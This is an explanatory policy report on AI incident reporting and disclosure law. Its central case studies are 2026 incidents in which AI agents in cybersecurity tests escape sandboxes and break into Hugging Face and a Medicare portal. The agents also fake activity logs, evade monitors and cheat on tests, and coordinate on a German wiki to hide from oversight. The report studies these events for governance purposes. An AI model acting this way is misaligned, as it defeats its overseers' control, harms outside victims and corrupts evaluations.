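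The Foundation also recommends MITRE ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems. MITRE also runs the CVE list of software flaws, but ATLAS catalogues methods of attack instead of flaws in particular products. It groups the methods by the attacker's goal, such as gaining access or stealing data, and illustrates them with case studies. A company building a hiring tool could check which of the methods would work on its design and decide what to do about each. ATLAS doesn't block attacks itself, and it can only list those that somebody has already described.

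### Reporting a flaw to the developer

Outside researchers find many of the weaknesses that a company's own tests miss. For ordinary software, the established routine is to report a flaw to the company privately, give it time to fix the flaw, typically 90 days, and then publish the details. The flaw's CVE number lets security teams confirm that they are discussing the same flaw and check whether they have the affected version.

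EchoLeak was handled this way and received the identifier CVE-2025-32711. The process was slow but suited the problem, because one company owned the product and could close the specific path the data had taken.

A flaw in a model's behaviour is harder to handle because it may not appear on every attempt. Suppose a researcher finds a style of request that makes a model give dangerous instructions in 7 of 50 attempts, and the developer then tries it ten times. If the true rate is 14 percent, there is a 22 percent chance that none of the developer's attempts will produce dangerous instructions, and the developer might wrongly close the report.

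Suppose instead that the developer confirms the problem and retrains the model, and the request now works once in 500 attempts. Someone has to decide what rate counts as fixed, whereas a software flaw is usually either present or gone. A different wording or the next version of the model may also bring the old rate back after the developer has closed the report.

The same request may also work on models from other companies, as jailbreaks often do. If the researcher tells only the first developer and publishes after 90 days, the other companies learn of the flaw at the same time as any attackers. A CVE entry normally names affected products and versions, so it fits poorly with a weakness that several unrelated models share. If one of the models has downloadable weights, its developer can release a better version but can't recall the copies people already have.

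Many AI flaws aren't security weaknesses. A researcher might show that a chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in poor English. No attacker is involved, so the researcher's report may not fit a company's security programme, even though the flaw could do more harm than many software bugs.

### Protecting the people who find flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman et al., 2025) makes three proposals that address most of these difficulties. The first is a standard flaw report and rules of conduct for researchers. A report that gives the model version, the exact steps and the failure rate would help the developer in the example above run enough trials.

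Longpre and colleagues' second proposal is for companies to accept reports on a broad range of flaws, including those unrelated to security, and to protect the people who send them. A company's terms of use often forbid attempts to get round its safeguards, so someone who tests them honestly can lose their account or receive a legal threat. Longpre and colleagues want companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. This protection is separate from a safe harbour for companies that report their own incidents. In an earlier paper, Longpre and several of the same researchers also asked companies not to suspend such researchers' accounts.

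A malicious user could claim to be doing research, but rules of conduct reduce this problem by letting a company refuse protection to anyone who harms users or keeps a flaw secret in order to exploit it. A more basic limit is that a company's promise binds only the company, so it wouldn't protect a researcher if the agent they were testing broke into somebody else's website.

The third proposal is shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone affected, such as a centre that coordinates disclosure between companies. It would address flaws that several models share, but it would also hold details of many unrepaired weaknesses, making it an attractive target for thieves.

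The Code of Practice adopts only part of this. Signatories must give outsiders a secure way to report security problems and, where appropriate, run bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. These bounties are for testing public-facing network software, so a company could satisfy the measure without paying anyone to find jailbreaks.

Laboratories' bounty programmes had similar limits in 2025. OpenAI raised its top payment for exceptional security findings to $100,000 in March, but that programme excluded jailbreaks. Google's AI bounty, opened in October, paid up to $30,000. It covered attacks that made an AI product leak data or take harmful actions, but not jailbreaks or other problems with what a model writes.

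OpenAI and Anthropic ran separate contests for jailbreaks that unlocked a whole range of dangerous answers, with prizes of up to $25,000. Both companies chose who could take part, and OpenAI's biology contest required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is sensible for a method of extracting advice on biological weapons, but another developer whose model has the same weakness may learn of it only if OpenAI chooses to share it.

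## Did the reporting rules catch the AI agent break-ins of 2026?

The reporting rules mostly didn't catch them. In 2026, AI agents broke into other companies' systems, took over a public website and sent unwanted forms to government bodies, and no American law clearly required the developers to report any of it. The European Commission received reports, but lawyers disagree about whether the developers had to send them. Much of what the public knows came from the developers, who often disclosed more than any law required, though sometimes only after somebody else had found the problem.

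### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented case began during an OpenAI test of how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The test used a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and turned off some of the safeguards that its public products use so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of what followed, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, also took part.

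Some agents that couldn't solve their tasks went looking for the answers, and guessed that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives these dates:

- Late May: agents got onto the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed, and also saw an agent using an internal server as a message board.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity inside the research network. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run didn't need to stop.
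- 5 July: after the overloaded server failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
- 11 to 13 July: agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the breach without knowing who was behind it.
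- 19 July: a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network, and staff began stopping the tests.
- 20 July: OpenAI connected its agents to the breach and told Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI told the public.

OpenAI took eight days from the start of the intrusion to notice that something was wrong, and nine to tell the victim, Hugging Face. By then Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the attack on its own, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data.

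The delay is longer if counted from the earlier warnings. OpenAI told Hugging Face 23 days after the June alert and about eight weeks after OpenAI staff first saw agents on the internet. The decision of 27 June is easier to criticise in hindsight, because a hacking test is bound to set off hacking alarms. But the responders already knew that agents were using the server to move around the network. OpenAI accepts that it could have acted sooner on some of the early signals.

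Part of the problem was that no single group knew everything that had happened. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the technical report, says that the leaders handling the July server failure didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. This matters for any law whose deadline starts when a company "discovers" an incident, because OpenAI's discovery could plausibly date from late May, 27 June, 5 July or 20 July, depending on whose knowledge counts and what they had to understand.

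The agents also gained nothing by persisting. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among them. Most of the agents already had a correct answer by cheating, but they kept going because they wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found it.

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model on 25 July and locked away its weights. It has since tightened its sandboxes and is extending its monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It is also writing rules for responding to model misbehaviour, including which behaviours staff must escalate, who can halt a test and when to notify outsiders. Those rules address the failure of 27 June fairly directly, since the decision that day was left to the people on call.

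### The outside review

OpenAI also let in three outside researchers: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days on its premises and looked at events between 26 June and 13 July, according to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the failure. The 27 June decision was therefore outside the review's scope, even though it fell within the dates covered.

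Critics thought these terms were too narrow. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, that the reviewers' access depended entirely on OpenAI's discretion and that they would want to stay on good terms with the company. But OpenAI had no duty to give anyone access. The reviewers also state that, except where they note otherwise, the company removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

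### Did California's law apply?

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force in July. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require injury, death or enormous damage, and the break-in caused none of these. Only the fourth kind, which covers models that deceive their developers, could apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) checked the break-in against each condition for this kind in July, when much less was known.

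One condition for reporting is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. Arnold and Llerena thought this possible but unproven, because the agents might have tried everything available without hiding it. The August findings strengthen the case. The outside reviewers found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, Mission Local reports. Agents also evaded automated security checks at both companies, though they made less effort to avoid humans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Faking the logs probably counts as deception, even if evading the checks may not.

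The law also requires the deception to have served to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents subverted controls when they got around the ones meant to keep them offline. They also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. A lawyer could still argue that the requirement was not met because the faked logs and the escape were separate acts.

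The law excludes events inside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior." That wording is narrower than KQED's description of the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking skill on assigned targets. Arnold and Llerena write that, as far as they knew, nobody had designed it to elicit an attack on a real company, so on their reading the exclusion probably doesn't apply.

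The last condition, that the event demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena consider the link between this break-in and mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage quite remote. They argue that a small increase in possible harm can't be enough, because nearly every improvement in a model's abilities brings one. But the law's own definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, which is what happened here. OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which suggests that it revealed some increase in risk, though the company could reply that it means risk in a looser sense than the statute does.

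California officials took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company. That describes the law fairly, but it doesn't explain which condition the hack failed to meet. Snow also testified 16 days before OpenAI and the outside reviewers published their findings. Given those findings, I think the case for reporting was stronger than the state suggested, although a developer could have decided in good faith that it had nothing to report.

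Arnold and Llerena object more to the design of the rules than to the result. A company often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or what an event implies about future risk, until someone investigates, and reports are meant to start that investigation.

A report under SB 53 would have added little anyway. Counting from 20 July, it would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly. It could also have been very brief, and the public couldn't have read it. State prosecutors have turned to other powers. California's attorney general has announced an investigation, Alabama's has subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states have told the company to preserve its documents.

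### Was it reportable in Europe?

OpenAI did tell the EU's AI Office about the break-in. A Commission official told reporters on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. This doesn't prove that either company was required to report. The Commission has made clear that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes, so a company unsure whether it must report has some reason to do so anyway.

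Herbosch and Hannes Bastians argued in October that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, concludes that even this incident probably fell outside the reporting rules, for two reasons. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, and the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. The model that did most of the damage was never on the market, and OpenAI was testing it internally.

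This argument is weakest for GPT-5.6 Sol. Küsters treats the case as one about an unreleased model, but OpenAI's technical report describes several things that agents running on GPT-5.6 did at Hugging Face. One agent ran code on a production server, and another copied part of a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI could answer that these agents ran with reduced safeguards and so differed from the product it sells. That would be harder to argue, because the duty applies to the model, and safeguards such as filters are outside it.

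The duty to report the attack to the AI Office is fragile because it depends on which models happened to be in the same test. If OpenAI had tested only the internal model that July, the break-in at Hugging Face could have been almost as serious, but the argument for reporting based on GPT-5.6 would no longer apply.

Whether the harm qualifies is also open to dispute. Nobody died and no power grid failed, so the case for a "serious incident" would have to rest on damage to property or on a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in the definition vague or undefined. The Code of Practice offers a simpler route because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI seems to have met that deadline easily if it runs from 20 July.

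The reporting deadline might run from 5 July rather than 20 July, however, because OpenAI's responders knew on that day that agents had taken over an internal server. If that was already a serious breach, the first report was due by 10 July, the day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Officials probably couldn't have prevented the attack with one day's notice, but they could have asked why the tests were running again.

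### The German wiki

While the Hugging Face case was getting wide news coverage, OpenAI knew of another case it hadn't disclosed. For about two months from mid-May, its agents used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German-language site about programming, to swap tips on cheating in their tests and hiding from human monitors. They made more than 15,000 edits. In June, after moderators started removing the pages, an agent used a spare page to tell the others how to get around the deletions.

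Independent researchers called the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages and published their findings on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents' activity had stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI addresses appeared on the site, which suggests that someone at the company had noticed. Reuters reported that staff had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but Nolan notes that it didn't say when it learned of the wiki.

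OpenAI explained that the episode resembled others it had already shared. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* also quotes the company as saying it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents. The company has a point, since there is no accepted standard for when a developer should announce strange behaviour in training. But similarity is a poor reason for silence, because if the same failure happened in two places, an outsider would want to know how common it was.

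After the Hugging Face disclosure, US Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. No US statute required the company to answer, and Ryan wrote that it had refused.

The Commission confirmed on 7 September that the EU had received a report from OpenAI, but its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, wouldn't disclose when it had arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the date matters most, because Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay". If the report arrived in June, the European rules obtained information that Congress couldn't, but if it arrived in September, OpenAI told regulators only what they could read in the press.

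It is also unclear which deadline applied. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, and neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether the models involved were on the market. OpenAI may well have filed a report that it wasn't strictly required to file.

### Smaller cases

OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing such incidents and began to publish more of them. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) put the total at 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June. The list is a real gain in openness, but the public learned of many incidents months after they happened, and OpenAI decided which ones to include.

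In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Neither SB 53 nor Article 55 would have prevented this delay, because even where they apply, they require companies to report to officials in California or Brussels, not to the organisation that suffered the breach.

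Anthropic made its first disclosures on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's. Its models, including Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. So these models didn't have to break out the way OpenAI's did.

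Anthropic has since built a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The company also reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that a search of recent internal tests found no model breaking through its sandbox software to reach outside systems. The search did find configuration mistakes that models had used, but none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

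In October Anthropic disclosed the 20 incomplete visa applications and the false police tip described earlier. More than two months passed before the police were told the tip was an error, a delay they called "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These two cases are the best evidence for voluntary disclosure, because probably nobody but Anthropic would have traced them to a model. The police had filed the tip as spam. Neither event comes close to meeting California's definition, because nobody was hurt and the models misled public bodies rather than their developer.

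| Case | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the victim or a government heard | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 19 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| German wiki | From mid-May | Weeks before September | EU report by 7 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| Medicare portal | June | — | September | — |
| Visa applications | May to August | — | By 9 October | Anthropic |
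| Police tip | July | Late September | Early October | Anthropic |

Hugging Face heard within nine days, far sooner than the others. It was also the only one that had already found the intrusion and published an account of it, which gave OpenAI an early clue and a strong reason to come forward.

### The Commission's planned investigations

Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the summer break-ins. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, a step first reported in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 9 October, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described the first such requests without naming the companies (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The requests covered external evaluation, the monitoring of how models are used, and security, including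 whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

These requests partly make up for the weakness of the reporting rules, because officials can ask questions without first showing that an event was a serious incident. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that companies can be fined just for refusing a request or giving misleading answers.

The Commission may next open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that these could begin that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the companies requests and was assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

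Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, so late reporting doesn't seem to be the main charge. This theory doesn't depend on what counts as a serious incident, but the research exemption is just as much of an obstacle to it, and legal experts had already questioned in October whether the Act covers internal research. The Commission could reply that a developer of marketed models has to manage the risks of its whole operation, and that an attack on another company's live servers is no longer just research. Another possible defence for the companies is that both break-ins happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained its power to fine.

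### Harm and release as conditions

California's law mostly applies only after someone has been hurt, and Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market. Together, these conditions leave out most of what happened in 2026, though each sounds reasonable on its own. Hugging Face, an outside company, suffered a serious breach, but the main model involved was unreleased. The false police tip involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had long since released, but the harm was trivial.

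Whether a model has been released is a particularly poor guide to how dangerous it is during testing. Developers run their most demanding tests before a model goes on the market, as Küsters observes, and they often remove safeguards to do it. OpenAI's precautions, like the law, depended on release. The company found that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it hadn't applied them to the internal tests, so the more capable model had weaker supervision than the public ones.

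The warnings that could have prevented the Hugging Face attack all came before any outsider suffered harm, so a rule that requires harm would have missed the escape in May, the alert in June and the server takeover of 5 July. There is a case for keeping the harm condition, though, since it keeps out trivial reports and a company can't easily dispute an injury.

Voluntary disclosure filled much of this gap in 2026. OpenAI's 38-page technical report disclosed far more than SB 53 could have required, and the company's leaders have since called for that law to be strengthened. But outsiders can't tell a company with no incidents from one that keeps quiet about them. In July, KQED found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, while Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers had disclosed nothing similar. By early September, Meta had also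 disclosed cases.

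## How should reporting rules be designed?

Lawmakers could choose among several ways to close the gaps that the 2026 break-ins exposed, and each choice limits the others. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, divides the design of a reporting system into seven choices and examines how nine American industries made them: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The last column of the table below describes California's SB 53 in terms of the same seven choices.

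| Choice | Options | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning how to prevent harm, or holding someone accountable for it | Some of each |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies or outsiders; to a company, a regulator or another body | Developers must report to the emergency services office, and the public may |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security |
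| How far the risk has developed | A hazard, exposure to the hazard, a near miss or actual harm | Mostly actual harm |
| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory, with fines for large developers |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Known to the state but not the public |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | An annual summary, and optional sharing with other agencies |

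Whether a reporting system is meant for learning or accountability affects almost every other part of its design. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. A pilot who nearly landed on the wrong runway will describe the mistake more frankly to someone who can't punish it, but a regulator that wants to penalise the mistake needs to know who made it.

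A government that wants both may therefore need two systems, as in aviation. Airlines must report certain accidents to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), while pilots and other staff can report lesser problems to NASA, which does not regulate airlines.

### Three sets of proposals

The research organisation GovAI published its proposals on 18 September 2026, two weeks after the story of the German wiki broke. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that governments:

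1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable attribution of agents, so that people can tell whose agent did something
5. specify what data developers must preserve
6. pilot safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports
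7. make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

Better attribution would help the victims directly. Hugging Face stopped its intruders without knowing who they belonged to, and the Philadelphia police had no reason to connect a false tip with an AI model.

Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, would base reporting rules on which information is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. That could include unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. They also want an agency to have narrow powers to revise the list, since some kinds of event will matter less once people understand them. A broad list need not be burdensome if the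 reports are short, and the law could reserve more demanding disclosures for fewer kinds of event.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, gave the industry's position in May 2026, before the break-ins became public. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for precise definitions, tied to concrete thresholds or categories of harm and written with input from the companies that must report. It would leave companies to share information about near misses voluntarily.

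All three want lessons to reach other developers and see fear of legal or commercial damage as an obstacle to candour. Arnold and Llerena agree with the Forum that a company shouldn't have to finish its analysis before the first report is due. The three disagree mainly about how much the law should require.

### Mandatory, voluntary or both?

NASA's aviation reporting system is the best example of successful voluntary reporting. It has received more than two million reports since 1975, some with information about hazards that was unavailable elsewhere. NASA removes the reporters' names, and the FAA generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The FAA also involved the industry early in designing the system.

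The American railway regulator copied the system and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. A trusted recipient that does not punish reporters is evidently not enough to get companies to join and stay.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would behave like airlines. Developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details that an investigator might need. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. If an AI regulator worked as closely with developers as the FAA does with airlines, the relationship could also look like regulatory capture.

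Mandatory reporting has worked reasonably well for serious harm. One analysis estimated that manufacturers file 90 percent of the reports in the US drug regulator's main database because the law requires them to. Another study found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 percent on average under state laws that make companies report data breaches to the attorney general. The threat of having to report may have made companies more careful.

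But the wording of those breach laws mattered. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole saw 13.1 percent fewer complaints about data breaches. Carmakers similarly exploited unclear rules about which documents on safety defects they had to give the US road safety regulator. The Forum is therefore right to ask for precise definitions, although it mostly worries that vague rules produce too many reports, and in these two cases they produced too few.

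A mixed system would legally require reports of severe incidents and provide voluntary channels for the rest. Dixon and Frase argue for this approach in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They would also give the public a simple way to report incidents, and use a standard classification so that reports from different sources can be compared.

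People often report problems to whoever they dealt with directly. In a European Commission poll, 81 percent of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26 percent told the manufacturer and 10 percent told a public authority. A government portal for AI incidents may therefore receive few reports from users unless the companies that serve them pass on their complaints.

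Adding channels also makes reporting more complicated. In cybersecurity, 22 US federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a simpler model. It takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and sends each to the right agency. A similar centre for AI would help a developer that now has to send different reports about one stolen model to several offices.

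### Should near misses count?

Near misses are the largest source of information that a harm-based rule excludes. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18 percent caused minor or temporary harm, and less than 1 percent caused major harm. If those proportions held elsewhere, a rule limited to major harm would collect fewer than 10 of every 1,000 reports. By another estimate from medicine, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

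The same numbers support the case against a legal duty. If near misses are 300 times as common, an agency that must read about each one could have 300 times the work. AI could make this worse, because a company's software might block thousands of planted instructions a day, and each could count as a near miss under a loose definition. The Forum argues that broad duties make the most important reports harder to find. It adds that companies will share less with one another if joining a voluntary exchange can trigger a duty to report to the government.

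The Forum has run such an exchange since March 2025. Members can share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum says the first year led to concrete safety improvements, but it gives no examples, so outsiders can't check the claim. Because the exchange began with member companies only, a government or a smaller developer could miss a warning that six companies had seen.

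In other industries, near-miss reporting is usually voluntary, and researchers broadly agree that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. GovAI's proposed duty to report near misses goes further than most of these precedents, and it would be easier to defend if it covered only a narrow class of them. The federal agencies' definition of a control incident is a possible starting point, because it includes an agent that defeats its operator's controls but excludes an attack that a filter blocked.

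### Incidents inside the company

GovAI and the Institute for Law and AI both want reporting rules to cover models that are not on the market. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, and to often use them with fewer safeguards than customers do. If those models speed up the developers' research, the gap between what companies and governments know could widen.

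The main objection is that companies may test less if they have to report bad results. Arnold and Llerena would reduce this incentive by requiring a minimum standard of risk assessment, so that companies couldn't avoid reporting by skipping the assessment. They would also let companies anonymise and combine some reports.

Most internal events don't need a report within days. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for these, partly because a fixed schedule doesn't encourage companies to rush an assessment before a launch. A company busy containing an incident could send a simple notice first and the details later. The Forum treats sharing internal test results with a government as voluntary.

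### Candour and liability

Individuals and companies often cite fear of liability as a reason for not reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72 percent of doctors said they would be more likely to report an incident if nobody could obtain the report for use in a lawsuit. The survey measured stated intentions, and companies with legal departments may respond differently. But Wei and Heim also cite evidence that companies worried about lawsuits deliberately keep fewer records, which would make even a mandatory report less useful.

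*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes combining a liability safe harbour with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The safe harbour would give companies a reason to report, and the penalties would give them a reason to do so accurately.

Too wide a safe harbour would protect companies from the consequences of the incident itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed US framework, notes that liability for severe harm "with no blanket safe harbor" would attach consequences to the framework's other obligations.

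The law can encourage frank reporting and still let victims sue if it protects the report but not the conduct it describes. Suppose a developer reports that its AI agent broke into a clinic's server and copied patient files. The clinic couldn't use the report in court, but it could still sue using its own logs and other evidence. The developer would lose little by being frank, and the clinic would be no worse off than if the developer had kept quiet. There is little direct evidence on how AI companies would respond, so GovAI's suggestion to run a pilot is sensible.

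### Who investigates?

A company's report usually gives the company's own explanation of what went wrong. Dixon and Frase want an independent agency to investigate the root causes of significant incidents, and GovAI would require such investigations for incidents above some level of seriousness. Neither the EU nor the three US states currently requires them. The three researchers who reviewed the Hugging Face case had access only because OpenAI agreed to it.

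The National Transportation Safety Board is the obvious model. It can't regulate anyone, is insulated from politics, and lets outside experts take part in its investigations. Companies cooperate partly because doing so gives them access to what the investigators learn.

Arnold and Llerena would give authorities investigative powers, because nobody can list in advance everything a report should cover. After the Hugging Face attack, they wanted to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what incentives the agents had, how their safeguards differed from those of public models, and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before. California's short report doesn't have to include any of this information.

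An AI investigator would have more trouble with evidence than a crash investigator does, because developers can change a model or delete its logs within hours. GovAI's recommendation on preserving data therefore needs to apply before an investigation begins. Wei and Heim add that researchers haven't agreed on methods for investigating AI incidents. The small number of companies helps, though. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that, with so few, government assessors could carry out pre-release assessments faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. The same reasoning could apply to a small investigation board.

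### Confidential reports and staff to read them

Confidentiality makes sense for unrepaired security flaws, but secrecy about safety failures prevents others from learning from them. Fully anonymous reporting works poorly for companies because officials can't ask follow-up questions. Most mandatory systems for companies in the nine industries either disclose the reporter's identity or keep it confidential.

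The International Atomic Energy Agency's reporting system for nuclear power shares lessons from incidents without publishing every report. It generally requires member countries to first have national systems, which filter reports and pass on the incidents from which others can learn. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to warn companies with the same weakness and, where appropriate, the public. They find it confusing that some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of internal use, which may be the most relevant to national security. They also point out that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act permits confidentiality agreements with other countries, so American officials could eventually learn from reports to the AI Office.

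Whoever receives the reports must be able to understand them. The Forum wants governments to build this capacity alongside the reporting duty, because requiring reports doesn't ensure that anyone can respond to them. IAPS likewise asks for dedicated funding. Arnold and Llerena expect that agencies will need both technical staff and outside auditors. Money may not be the only difficulty, since Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might make the regulators themselves look bad.

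### What twenty jurisdictions have chosen

Most governments have so far adopted few or no rules for incident reporting. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 countries that have no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. It found 27 provisions that impose or recommend some kind of incident reporting. Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates had none, and France and Germany had only the EU's.

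Schwab and colleagues argue that an enforceable duty needs four things: a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Nineteen of the 27 provisions state no consequence. Only three state both a deadline and a consequence. Two of these are in the EU AI Act, and the third is a Brazilian rule for the courts' own use of generative AI. Among the jurisdictions surveyed, which don't include the United States or China, only the EU has a binding rule in force that requires developers or other providers to report serious AI incidents.

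| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Consequence of not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days | Fines |
| Brazil's rule for courts | Public bodies in the judiciary | An adverse event involving generative AI | 72 hours | Corrective action |
| India's rules for online intermediaries | Intermediaries, such as online platforms | Material involving an offence that another law says must be reported | None | Loss of legal protection |
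| South Korea's guidelines for finance | Financial companies | An AI incident that could become a systemic risk, or concern that one may occur | "Immediately" | None |

India has also proposed a national database for reporting AI incidents without the threat of a penalty. A committee on AI in finance recommended a similarly tolerant approach to early disclosure. India is the only jurisdiction in the survey where the absence of a penalty is a deliberate choice. Neither proposal is binding, so it is too early to know whether companies will report more as a result.

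South Korea's financial guidelines go furthest on near misses, because companies should report when they are merely concerned that an incident may occur. The EU's Code of Practice defines near misses, but a developer would tell the AI Office about one only after judging that it materially undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable. The developer would do so by updating its safety documents, not by filing an incident report. The Korean trigger is simpler and gives companies less discretion, but the guidelines are voluntary and cover only finance.

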